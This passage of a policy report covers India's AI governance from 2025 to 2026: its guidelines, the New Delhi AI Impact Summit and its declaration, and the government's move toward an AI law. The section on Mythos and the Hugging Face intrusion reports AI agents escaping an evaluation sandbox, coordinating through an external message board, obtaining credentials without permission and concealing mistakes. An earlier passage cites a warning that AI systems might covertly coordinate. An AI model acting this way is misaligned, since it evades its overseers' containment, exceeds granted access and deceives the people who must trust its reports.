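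The data protection act could help if the lender had used her personal data without permission. Prasada told Parliament that the government notified the act and its rules on 13 November 2025, eight days after the guidelines came out. But a lender can get proper consent for all the data it uses and still end up with a biased model. Consumer law covers unfair trade practices and poor service, and the committee thought it could cover harm from opaque algorithms in online commerce, but a woman who never got a loan may struggle to show that she bought a service.

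The committee's table of harms and laws lists four statutes for discrimination in hiring, which protect disabled people, transgender people, workers, and members of historically oppressed castes and tribes. It has no entry for discrimination in lending. The table is only illustrative, so a lawyer might find grounds for a claim elsewhere, but the woman cannot tell from the guidelines which law the lender has broken.

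She also lacks evidence. She knows about only one refusal, and seeing the pattern requires the records of all 2,000 applicants. The RBI could demand those records from a lender it supervises and order changes. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre has a standard for measuring fairness, but its use is voluntary. If the lender bought the model from a software company, the RBI might have to work through the lender to find out how the company built it. India could close much of this gap without a general AI law by requiring lenders to test their models for bias and report the results to the RBI.

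### The December 2025 decision and the arguments about it

On 19 December 2025 Prasada told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, that India did not "at this stage" need a "horizontal" AI law, meaning a single law for all sectors (Press Information Bureau, *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI*, 2025). He confirmed that the guidelines created no statutory independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies.

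Prasada also said that the guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems", which overstates their effect. The committee recommended extra safeguards for sensitive uses, but it banned nothing and left the classification of risks to later work. Any binding restriction would have to come from an existing law or a regulator's order.

S. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, had explained the government's thinking three days earlier. He said India already had many laws and he preferred to avoid another unless it was "absolutely necessary", according to *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI* (2025), a Press Trust of India report in The Week. MeitY also told the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that it viewed AI through the "prism" of user harm, the phrase Chandrasekhar had used in 2023.

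There is a good case for this position. Fraud is a crime whether or not the fraudster uses AI, and police and courts already know the law. The RBI understands lending better than a new AI regulator would. Specific amendments can also be quicker to write than a general statute, which needs a definition of AI that will still work after several more years of progress. MeitY's 2024 advisory had shown the problems that can arise when officials try to control all "unreliable" models at once.

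A new law would not by itself fix weak enforcement either. The committee admitted that officials and regulators often lack the technical knowledge to assess AI or manage its risks. If the RBI cannot examine a credit model, an AI act would not give it the expertise to do so. Funding trained staff might protect borrowers sooner.

But existing law mostly responds after someone has suffered harm and can prove it, which the refused borrower cannot easily do. The problem is worse with a frontier model that could help people attack power grids or banks, because the first clear proof of harm might be a disaster. The committee warned that AI systems might coordinate covertly and cause a "disruptive loss of control". It recommended human oversight at critical points, with automatic circuit breakers where events move too fast for people, as in algorithmic trading. Yet the guidelines give no Indian authority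 the power to demand a dangerous model for testing before its release.

The committee's reasoning about evidence also has a weakness. It judged a separate law unnecessary on "the current assessment of risks", while recommending the database and risk classification that India would need to assess those risks properly. India had no system for recording incidents, so a shortage of recorded incidents is poor evidence of safety. This does not prove that India needed a general law in 2025, but the government should have treated the decision as provisional and collected the missing evidence quickly.

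India also had options between voluntary guidelines and something like the EU's AI Act. The committee's survey of other countries includes Japan, whose AI law of May 2025 set up a national strategy centre and relies on non-binding guidelines, and South Korea, whose law imposes moderate fines. India could have passed a short act that gave the safety institute a legal basis and required reports of serious incidents, and left everything else to existing laws. By the end of March 2026, a parliamentary standing committee had recommended that the government explore comprehensive legislation against the misuse of AI, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary*.

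### Binding rules on synthetic content

The government had already made one exception on 20 February 2026, when amendments to its rules for online platforms took effect. The amendments cover deepfakes and other realistic AI-generated audio and video. The law firm CMS's guide, *AI laws and regulation in India*, calls them the country's first binding obligations specific to AI.

MeitY asked platforms to act against deepfakes in advisories in 2023 and 2024, but the advisories' legal force was doubtful. The 2026 rules are secondary legislation under the Information Technology Act, so platforms have to comply. They include a three-hour limit for removing deepfakes (Singh, 2026, *Communications and Information Technology Committee calls for comprehensive AI law*). Fast removal matters because a fake video can reach most of its audience within a day, but the limit also gives platforms very little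 time to question a mistaken demand.

A deepfake victim is in a much stronger position than the refused borrower. If someone uses a doctor's cloned face to sell a fake medicine, the doctor can see the video and where it appeared. The Information Technology Act and the criminal code both punish cheating by impersonation, and the code also covers forgery and defamation. Police can pursue the person who made the video while the platform takes it down.

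Even so, the new rules apply only to intermediaries. A fraudster can make the video on a home computer with an open-weight model and face no legal control until posting it. The maker of the software may have no duties under the rules, and a company that runs an online video generator has them only if the law classifies it as an intermediary. The committee had wanted Parliament to settle that question by amending the Information Technology Act. Vaishnaw later went further and said that there was "a requirement for a new law", because the world of AI was so different from that of 2000, when India passed the act (exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw*).

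## The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, February 2026

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park, and the first in a developing country. It drew about 600,000 people and 22 heads of state or government, according to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie India essay collection. Governments and companies made only voluntary promises at the summit, but India's binding rules on synthetic content took effect on its closing day, 20 February 2026.

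### India as co-chair in Paris

France held the previous summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-chaired it with President Emmanuel Macron and gave the opening address. According to the Embassy of India, Paris (2025), Modi called for a collective effort to set standards and address risks. He said governance also meant promoting innovation and giving everyone access to AI, especially in the Global South.

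In preparation for the summit, Abhishek Singh, the MeitY official who had chaired the 2024 consultation on a safety institute, led the working group on governance with Henri Verdier of the French foreign ministry. Their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes seven months of meetings among 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. The group's task was to find points of agreement and map the areas of AI that needed governing.

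The summit ended with a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Its signatories promised to advance the public interest, narrow digital divides and speed up progress towards the UN's Sustainable Development Goals (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Their plans included a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory of AI's energy use and a network to study AI's effects on jobs, according to Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a web page that compares the summits' texts.

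CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counts 61 countries and regional blocs among the signatories, including China and India. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. The British government thought the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security, DW reported. The American government reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

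Modi said in his closing address that India would be happy to host the next summit, as IANS's *India happy to host next AI Action Summit* reported. The same day, the embassy described this as an announcement that India would host it. India therefore had a year to find wording that could win back two governments with nearly opposite complaints.

### From "safety" to "impact"

India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit, after Britain had chosen "Safety" for its summit's name and France "Action". In a background note, IndiaAI explained that AI was disrupting employment, worsening biases and driving up energy use, and that governments had to move beyond "aspirational frameworks" to "concrete, measurable impact". The note mentions AI's promise and its "perils", by which IndiaAI meant harm from systems already in wide use more than the danger of new models whose abilities nobody fully understands.

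The name also continued NITI Aayog's 2018 argument that a country can lead by using AI well. Singh and colleagues say India aims to move the discussion from who builds the most capable model to how other countries can use such models in farming, health, education and government.

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he approved of the new names but doubted they were "much more than cosmetic". The summits' declarations suggest he was wrong. Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in the Seoul Declaration, six in the Paris statement and none in the New Delhi declaration. The count is crude, since governments can agree to test dangerous models without using the word "safety", but they made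 no such agreement in New Delhi.

### What governments agreed to

The leaders met on 19 February, and India published their declaration two days later. The declaration (Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) covers seven themes, which India called "chakras" and grouped under three "sutras": people, planet and progress. Each theme had a working group led by an Indian official, in most cases with one or two other countries. Of the 11 foreign co-chairs Abraham lists, seven were developing countries: Brazil, Egypt, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. Balaraman Ravindran, who had led the committee behind India's own guidelines, chaired the group on safe and trusted AI with Brazil and Japan.

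The declaration has a short passage on each theme and mentions the initiatives that go with it.

| Theme | Accompanying initiative | Wording in the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI Resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | "take note" |
| Economic Growth and Social Good | Global AI Impact Commons | "take note" |
| Secure and Trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, with a guidance note | "recognize the development of" |
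| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | "take note" |
| Access for Social Empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge and practices | "take note" |
| Human Capital | Principles for reskilling; a playbook on workforce development | "take note" |
| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | Guiding principles on resilient and efficient AI; a playbook on infrastructure | "recognize" (principles); "take note" (playbook) |

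Governments at the summit took note of most of India's initiatives but "welcomed" none, whereas G20 leaders in 2023 had "welcomed" two of India's three initiatives on digital public infrastructure. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the summit's short text.

The signatories state only one thing they themselves "will" do, which is to "work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity, "while respecting national sovereignty". They also "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations" and look forward to more cooperation. They set no deadline, offered no money and arranged no review of progress. It is hard to think of a government action that would clearly break these promises.

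The passage on "Secure and Trusted AI" comes closest to dealing with the dangers of AI. In it, governments note that it remains important to better understand "potential security aspects". They recognise the value of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation".

"Security" here can mean protecting an AI system from theft or tampering. It can also refer to governments' concern that even a well-protected model could help someone make a biological weapon. The wording can cover both, but the signatories did not commit to measuring the second kind of danger.

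At the earlier Bletchley and Seoul summits, governments including India's acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm and planned to define thresholds for severe risk. The New Delhi text contains no thresholds, no reference to safety institutes and no plan for outside testing. The words "frontier", "risk", "harm" and "human rights" do not appear in it.

One of the Carnegie India essays describes the change as broadening the earlier focus on safety to include security. That is too generous, since the Bletchley signatories had already singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern, and India kept the general idea of security but dropped the specific dangers.

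### Who endorsed the declaration

News reports gave different totals for endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration, partly because more joined after the summit and partly because some were not countries. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave the official total on 21 February as 88 countries and international organisations. Business Today (2026) reported 86 countries, a count that excludes the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

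By 24 February, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined the declaration, bringing the total to 91 countries and organisations, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives a figure of 89 countries and the EU, which is the same total without IFAD. An undated list in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has 89 names in all, because it includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala.

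The foreign ministry's list now has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and IFAD. Colombia is the latest addition. In one place, Singh and colleagues give the total as 92 countries plus the EU and IFAD, which counts the two organisations twice.

The list of endorsements is broad but uneven. All 27 EU member states and every member of the G7 endorsed the declaration, but only 12 of Africa's 54 countries did. South Africa and Nigeria are missing, although Nigeria co-chaired one of the working groups. The African Union Commission had signed in Paris but is not on the New Delhi list. A missing name doesn't prove that a government objected, since some may not have replied. But India presented the summit as a platform for the Global South, and the declaration received proportionally more support in Europe than in Africa.

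### The American and Chinese endorsements

On 20 February, before India released the declaration, Kratsios told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Daily Tribune's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026), an AFP report, confirms the date. Kratsios argued that AI governance "must be local" and that focusing on "speculative risks" protected established companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He also dismissed international efforts that were "purely symbolic" or required countries to give up self-determination.

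The United States was nonetheless among the 88 endorsers announced the following day. Its endorsement was consistent with its rejection of global governance, because the declaration creates none. The text was already weak before the speech. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft circulated to European delegations on 10 February, matches the final version almost word for word, and the later changes mostly corrected grammar and spelling.

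Earlier changes in wording may have made it easier for the United States to support the declaration. Abraham's page lists working groups on "Inclusion for Social Empowerment" and "Safe and Trusted AI". In the declaration, these themes became "Access for Social Empowerment" and "Secure and Trusted AI". The declaration also avoids the words "sustainable", "inclusive" and "diversity". The American government had reportedly objected to the ideas behind the last two in Paris. No public evidence shows who asked for the new wording.

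Britain's endorsement is harder to explain from the text. In Paris, the British government had wanted more clarity on global governance, and the New Delhi Declaration is less specific than the Bletchley one. The declaration's references to security may have helped, or Britain may simply have wanted to support India as host.

China had signed the Paris statement, so its endorsement was less surprising. The declaration respects national sovereignty, names no country and requires no Chinese company to open a model to foreign testers. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, a DeepLearning.AI article, relays one participant's impression that there was almost no Chinese participation in the summit itself.

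Because both governments are on the list, India could fairly say it had found language the two leading AI powers would accept. The list also includes Russia and Ukraine, and Israel and Iran. Governments with such different interests could agree because none had to change its policy.

The American delegation included senior officials from the State and Commerce departments, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Kratsios announced loans and other finance for countries buying American AI systems, a scheme to combine those systems with products from local companies, and a "Tech Prosperity Corps" of volunteers to help install them. He called this "real AI sovereignty", meaning that a country should own and control its AI infrastructure even if the parts came from abroad. A developing country could accept the offer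 without a multilateral agreement, and would then have a practical reason to prefer American systems.

### The companies' promises

Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at the opening ceremony on 19 February, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). Thirteen companies and other developers signed. Telecomlive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. *The Big Picture*, by the consultancy The Asia Group, adds Amazon and Cohere.

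They made two promises, which Rediff's *AI Impact Commitments in New Delhi* gives in Vaishnaw's words:

- to advance understanding of "real-world AI usage through anonymised and aggregated insights", so that governments have better evidence for policy on jobs, skills and economic change;
- to strengthen "multilingual and contextual evaluations", so that AI works across languages, cultures and practical uses, "especially in the Global South".

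If usage data showed that Indians in one occupation had suddenly begun using chatbots for most of their tasks, MeitY could look for effects on hiring before they appeared in official statistics. But the data alone can't establish whether those workers are becoming more productive or losing their jobs. The companies would also measure usage themselves. They can share the results directly or through international collaborations, according to The Sunday Guardian.

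The promise on languages is more closely related to safety testing. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call the promise the first of its kind and credit it to years of work by researchers and campaigners. They cite a Microsoft Research survey which found that some languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark.

Bhatia and colleagues use tuberculosis to show the limits of translated tests. The disease is common in India and much rarer in most Western countries, so a health test written for Americans and translated into Hindi might not cover it. A chatbot could pass such a test and still give Indian patients poor advice. They cite Samiksha as an example of a better method. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project developed this set of tests with Indian community health workers, who know which words patients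 use and how long an answer they want.

Vaishnaw's wording does not specify how many languages a company must test, when it must test them or whether it must publish the scores. Bhatia and colleagues therefore want detailed results published regularly and tests run by people the companies did not choose. India's safety institute could do some of this work through its planned cells.

Neither of the New Delhi promises, which Fortune (2026) called "a pair of safety commitments", covers the most severe dangers. At the earlier Seoul summit, 16 leading AI companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Under these, Abraham writes, companies define which risks are intolerable, test for them before and after release, and hold back a model if they cannot reduce the danger enough. The New Delhi commitments left those promises unchanged. Similar companies attended the New Delhi summit, and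 India asked them for usage data and language tests, which it had a better chance of getting.

### The charter, the two commons and the science network

Little seems to have been published since spring 2026 about the progress of the summit's other initiatives. By May, IndiaAI had posted 12 documents from the summit under *Key Outcomes*, including the declaration and the company commitments. For most of the initiatives, only the document is clearly in place, not the service it describes.

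**The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI** is a voluntary framework for widening access to basic AI resources, such as computing power and datasets, and for supporting local innovation. Singh and colleagues count 25 countries and international organisations that had endorsed it by the end of April. Most of the declaration's signatories only took note of the charter, although Harvard's Ash Center describes them as having endorsed it.

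The Ash Center also points out that governments struggle to define "diffusion". It could mean the number of people using AI, the number of local businesses building products with it, or its share of the economy. These measures can diverge, since a country where everyone uses a foreign chatbot has many users but may have no AI industry. Kavita Bhatia, then chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, defended diffusion in a co-written article as an alternative to concentrating AI resources, according to The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes ‘democratic diffusion’ of technology*. By that standard, progress would mean more developing countries with their own computing power, data and developers. The declaration sets no target for any of these.

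**The Global AI Impact Commons** collects examples of AI projects that have already helped people, so that other countries can copy them. Each entry uses a standard format covering results, partners, costs, staffing, and the changes needed to use the project elsewhere. One entry describes Adalat AI, a system used in Indian courtrooms. It is now being tried in Africa because many countries there share India's common-law tradition and the system needs modest resources. The repository puts NITI Aayog's "garage" idea into practice by letting other developing countries look up what India has built.

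Carnegie India helped to create the repository, so its account is not independent, but Singh and colleagues acknowledge the repository's weaknesses. Someone has to check new entries and update old ones, which requires a permanent organisation and steady funding. They also suggest including failures. If ten hospitals tried the same diagnostic tool and it helped patients in three, a repository that listed only those three could lead a health minister elsewhere to think the tool had worked every time.

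**The Trusted AI Commons** is the shared platform for safety tools, meant to offer free evaluation software, benchmarks, methods for attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and ways to reduce bias. CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian think tank, describes a small secretariat hosted by India, an informal steering group that meets twice a year, and volunteers who contribute tools. By February, UNICEF and 22 countries, including Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom, had endorsed it, but the United States had not.

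The platform could help a country that wants to check an AI system before buying it. A Tanzanian ministry choosing software to screen benefit claims could adapt an existing fairness test at much less cost than inventing one. It would still need staff to run the test and interpret the result.

In February the Trusted AI Commons was still being planned. The OECD was collecting open-source tools for it until 31 March, and IndiaAI later posted its framework. As of early December, there appears to be no public evidence that the full platform is operating. India had offered to host the secretariat for other countries' safety tools, although its own safety institute had not yet been formally constituted. The institute would be an obvious home for the secretariat, but it has very little money for extra work.

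One of the Carnegie India essays calls the working group's proposal an "AI Safety Commons". This appears to be an earlier name for the same project. If so, the word "safety" disappeared from the project's title as well as from the declaration.

**The International Network of AI for Science Institutions** is supposed to connect research bodies that use AI in their work, and to pool their expertise and equipment. A laboratory with good climate data but few chips could, for example, work with one that has spare computing power. Governments took note of the network, and IndiaAI has posted a document on it, but there appears to be no public budget or list of members. The network is separate from the international network of safety institutes.

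Smaller groups of countries backed other documents. CPPR reports that 24 countries endorsed the principles on skills and reskilling, while 20 countries and UNICEF endorsed an Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI. The alliance could keep the word "inclusion" because it did not need every country's support.

### Investment pledges

Some of the summit's most widely reported figures concerned investment rather than governance. Vaishnaw put infrastructure investment commitments at more than $250 billion, according to NewsX, while Singh and colleagues put AI investment announcements at over $200 billion. Two Indian conglomerates account for most of either total. Reliance Industries pledged $110 billion over seven years, and Adani Enterprises pledged $100 billion by 2035 for data centres powered by renewable energy. Tata Consultancy Services also announced plans with OpenAI for a one-gigawatt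 data centre.

Companies can delay or reduce these planned investments if demand, finance or electricity supplies fall short. The pledges suggest that investors expect India to become a large market for computing, but they do not show that other governments have accepted India's ideas about AI. Investors might have made the same pledges without a declaration.

The investments could conflict with one of the summit's themes, resilient and efficient AI. India supports the guiding principles on this theme, which encourage developers to save energy and measure how much power and water their systems use. But India's data-centre capacity could grow from about 1.5 gigawatts in 2025 to 9 gigawatts by 2030, much of it in cities that are already short of water. The main national rules on environmental assessment do not explicitly cover data centres, and MeitY's 2023 guidelines on their efficiency are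 only advisory. India could give the principles some force by making water and energy reporting a condition of the tax breaks it already offers.

### The dispute over breadth and safety

Critics of the summit mainly complained that India had pushed safety aside and that nobody could enforce what governments and companies had promised. CPPR cites Amnesty International's view that AI summits have produced "soft governance instruments" instead of meaningful action. It also repeats Tech Policy Press's criticism of who set the agenda. Heads of state and technology executives had their own high-level meetings, while trade unions, human rights defenders and marginalised communities had no equivalent.

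CPPR adds that the summit did little about the power of the largest AI companies. Linda Griffin of Mozilla, which held one of the few sessions on competition, warned there that "dependency-oriented partnerships are not true partnerships". A government can get cheap access to a foreign model and still have little choice when the supplier raises its prices or changes its terms. The declaration's passage on access to AI resources does not address this problem.

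The summit's defenders reply that its purpose was to get so many countries to take part. The NBC News report *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (Jett and Perlo, 2026) sums up the pitch as a refusal to leave the future of AI to Washington and Beijing. Takshashila Institution's *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026) welcomes rival powers' endorsement and argues that long-term economic gains come from using a technology widely. The Asia Group thinks the non-binding form made it easier for countries to join. CPPR, though critical, sees an advantage in letting each country choose the initiatives that suit its means.

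This reply is somewhat persuasive. A health ministry with no AI specialists gets little from a declaration on frontier models but might get a lot from a tested diagnostic tool. Given what Kratsios said, the United States would also probably not have endorsed a text with strong language on catastrophic risk. The United States and China had both accepted such language at Bletchley, but the United States had a different administration then.

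The reply does not explain why safety had to disappear altogether, because India was not limited to one document. The Bletchley and Seoul summits had each produced several texts with different signatories. India did the same in New Delhi, where about two dozen countries endorsed the charter and the Trusted AI Commons. It could have kept the main declaration as broad as it was and invited willing governments to sign a separate document on testing frontier models.

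Without the United States, such a document would have had little influence over most of the leading developers. It could still have committed its signatories to share test results, or to ask for the same evidence of safety when they bought AI systems. A shared request for evidence from countries with very large numbers of users would have given companies a commercial reason to respond.

Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. One of the Carnegie India essays suggests that the summit should explore creating an international body, modelled on CERN, to audit AI models for countries and start-ups that cannot afford to do so. NITI Aayog proposed a "CERN for AI" in 2018, but for research rather than auditing. An auditing body would need money and access to companies' models, and the governments that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration did not promise to provide either.

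## March to December 2026: the government moves towards an AI law

When the New Delhi summit ended in February 2026, the Indian government still held that existing laws were enough to govern AI. By October, Vaishnaw was calling for a new law. In between, American developers had built models that could find flaws in software with little human help, and India's cybersecurity agency and central bank had begun preparing for attacks that used such models.

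### Mythos and the Hugging Face intrusion

Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. At first, it gave access only to selected organisations, for defensive cybersecurity work. A restricted release gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers get a comparable model, but it helps a country less if none of its organisations have access.

In June the US government imposed export controls on two other Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and required the company to restrict access by foreign nationals. Anthropic suspended access, then restored it less than two weeks later to more than 100 trusted American companies and institutions, as Lalitagauri Kulkarni recounted in an August column for Business Standard. An Indian bank that relied on one of these models for its defences could have lost access because of a US government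 decision.

In the second event, agents acted in ways their developer had not intended. In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. They worked together through an external message board and obtained credentials linked to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026). In September, OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected behaviour, including models concealing mistakes and acquiring credentials without permission.

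Shrivastava of the IndiaAI Mission cited both events when he called for regulation in October, though the two would need somewhat different rules. The main worry with Mythos is who gets to use the model, whereas the Hugging Face attack happened during a developer's own testing, before any customer was involved.

### How CERT-In responded

On 26 April, the cybersecurity agency CERT-In issued a high-severity advisory, *Defending Against Frontier AI Driven Cyber Risks*, which warned that AI was letting attackers work with unprecedented speed, scale and autonomy. Free Press Journal reported that the warning came amid what industry insiders called "Mythos" jitters.

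The speed at which attackers can exploit a flaw matters because organisations take time to install fixes. Suppose a software company announces a flaw and publishes a fix, which a bank needs 14 days to test and install. If attackers need 30 days to work out how to exploit the flaw, the bank will have installed the fix in time. If an AI model cuts the attackers' work to two days, the bank is exposed for 12 days.

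The advisory covered large organisations, small businesses and individual users. The law firm Khaitan & Co argued in *Frontier AI Risk Defence* (2026) that preparing for AI incidents was becoming a "baseline compliance expectation", even though CERT-In had framed the advisory as advice. A company that ignored it and then lost its customers' data might therefore struggle to persuade a regulator that it had taken reasonable care.

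On 25 May, CERT-In followed the advisory with a blueprint for reducing exposure to AI-assisted attacks, which JSA's *Indian Computer Emergency Response Team issues blueprint for reducing exposure* (2026) describes. In June, CERT-In issued guidelines for equipment manufacturers and technology providers. Prasada told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, that the guidelines required AI-assisted security testing, continuous monitoring, and plans for installing fixes and handling incidents.

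He also reported that CERT-In had run ten exercises on frontier AI threats in June and July, with 1,470 participants from 345 organisations in sectors such as power, telecoms, banking and health (webindia123's *Govt steps up cybersecurity measures against AI threats, committed to safe cyberspace* (2026), an ANI report). Those figures show wide attendance but don't measure how well participants performed. Prasada warned in the same reply that AI made phishing more convincing in many languages. This is a particular concern in India, where fraudsters once needed help from speakers of Tamil, Marathi and Bengali to deceive people fluently in each language.

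### The Reserve Bank and frontier AI

The RBI had begun preparing banks before it published its main assessment. At a press conference in early June, its deputy governor, Swaminathan J, said it had issued the necessary advisories and was ready for threats of this kind (Free Press Journal's *RBI Says It is Prepared for Cybersecurity Threats from Mythos AI* (2026)). But Asia Insurance Post reported that he was still waiting for operational details of how India would get access to Mythos. Once the RBI knew the terms on which India could take part, it would take further steps in consultation with the government and other regulators.

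By 9 June the RBI had told banks to assess their exposure to AI cyber threats before the end of the month. It told them to set up a structured security framework, identify existing weaknesses and run adversarial tests using AI, according to *RBI AI cybersecurity guidelines* (Anshu, 2026), a report in Business Standard's Hindi edition.

On 30 June the RBI published its half-yearly Financial Stability Report, which gives the collective view of a committee of India's financial authorities (RBI (2026)). RBI governor Sanjay Malhotra named technological disruption and geopolitical fragmentation as the two forces reshaping the global economy and financial system, according to Central Banking's *AI poses risk to global financial stability*.

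The report's third chapter, *Regulatory Initiatives in the Financial Sector* (2026), treats frontier models mainly as an operational risk, meaning they could cause losses by disrupting a bank's services or exposing its data. The RBI added that they could create systemic risk, because many institutions depend on the same few suppliers. For example, if 20 banks rented the same payment software, an attacker could use one newly discovered flaw against all of them.

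The RBI also surveyed 33 banks and 10 large non-bank lenders. Their biggest cyber concern for the coming year was AI-enabled attacks, yet 98% rated their current exposure to cyber risk as moderate or lower. Most described their preparation for AI threats as "Developing" or "Intermediate" rather than "Mature". Nearly all (93%) relied at least partly on outside vendors for security work such as monitoring and incident response, and three-quarters depended moderately to very heavily on outside technology companies for critical applications.

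Some answers were reassuring. Again, 93% reported little or no exposure to obsolete or unpatchable systems in their critical services. But a model like Mythos can find unknown flaws, and even a fully updated system has no defence against those until someone writes a fix. The institutions were also assessing themselves, and a bank that has never faced an AI-assisted attack can only estimate how it would cope.

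The RBI's proposed remedy is a cybersecurity strategy for the whole financial sector. An inter-ministerial group has been working on it since August 2025, and the draft was at an advanced stage by the end of June. The strategy would set common standards and specify what each financial regulator must do and by when. The RBI named CERT-In and the agency that protects critical information infrastructure as partners in this work, but did not mention the IndiaAI Safety Institute.

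This episode partly supports the government's earlier argument against a general AI law. The RBI, a specialist regulator, saw a new danger and used its existing powers to give banks instructions within about two months. But those powers cover only the institutions it supervises. The RBI could order a bank to test its defences, but it had to wait for an outside company's terms before it could examine the model that had caused the alarm.

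### The change of position, July to October

On 3 July, S. Krishnan, MeitY's most senior civil servant, said at an industry cybersecurity event in Delhi that new rules under existing laws had been adequate for the government's initial concerns about AI. He added, "We may need to make a new law" (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). In December 2025, he had wanted to avoid another law unless absolutely necessary.

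Krishnan presented this as the next step in a consistent policy. He and Vaishnaw had always said they would consider regulation "when the time is right", and that time now seemed to be arriving. This is partly true, since Prasada had told Parliament only that India did not need a general AI law "at this stage". Vaishnaw had also said in a June interview that the country might need a new legal framework and that the government was already talking to industry. Krishnan said his ministry could prepare a draft, but he could not comment on when legislation would appear (The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026)).

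On 8 October, at the Indian launch of the World Bank's World Development Report on AI, Vaishnaw said the time had come for a regulatory framework and promised a consultation paper within a month. He said, "I'll request the department to come out with a regulation-focused consultation paper" (The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026)), which suggests that the work was at an early stage and that a month was ambitious, even for a document that would only invite comments.

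On 23 October, at the NDTV World Summit in New Delhi, he went further and said that AI's risks now warranted a law and additional regulation. This time he promised the paper in the "coming weeks". EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) noted that he did not explain what prompted the change. The incidents of 2026 are a likely cause, given what Krishnan and Shrivastava had said, but the government has not publicly explained its reasoning.

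Some coverage made a law sound closer than it was. In October 2026 the Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi ran a headline saying a law would come "soon", but the article described consultations that would begin in the following weeks. After a consultation, MeitY would still have to draft a bill and Parliament would have to pass it. Drafting could be slow, since MeitY had still not circulated a draft of the Digital India Act two years after proposing it.

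### What the paper was expected to cover

Vaishnaw described safety in the use of AI as the most important subject. His other subjects were:

- deepfakes, which he said were improving so quickly that people struggled to recognise them;
- cybersecurity;
- harm to users, including "psychological disorders";
- training people in new skills;
- making sure that no section of society is left behind.

This is a broad list for one paper. Skills training mostly needs money and teachers, and binding rules already cover deepfakes. MeitY had also proposed tightening those rules to keep a label visible throughout an AI-generated video. Cybersecurity is most closely connected to the events that had alarmed officials, but Vaishnaw did not say whether the paper would cover the testing of frontier models.

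He again favoured a techno-legal approach and said that the technology industry "has to take the primary responsibility" for these risks. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) reported that the consultation paper would be the foundation of that framework. Aryan (2026) also reported, in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, that industry would have a large role in carrying out the rules.

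Vaishnaw's phrase "primary responsibility" could describe very different laws. Parliament could require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities, give the results to the government and pay a penalty if they concealed a failure. It could instead leave companies to write their own code of practice and decide whether they had followed it.

He announced one measure that would not need to wait for a law. The government planned to list approved companies and start-ups, and only these could bid to supply AI systems to its departments. Officials could make safety tests a condition of joining the list. That would protect people who deal with public services and might encourage companies to run the same tests for private customers, but it would give the government no power over models it wasn't buying.

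### Binding rules, voluntary commitments or both

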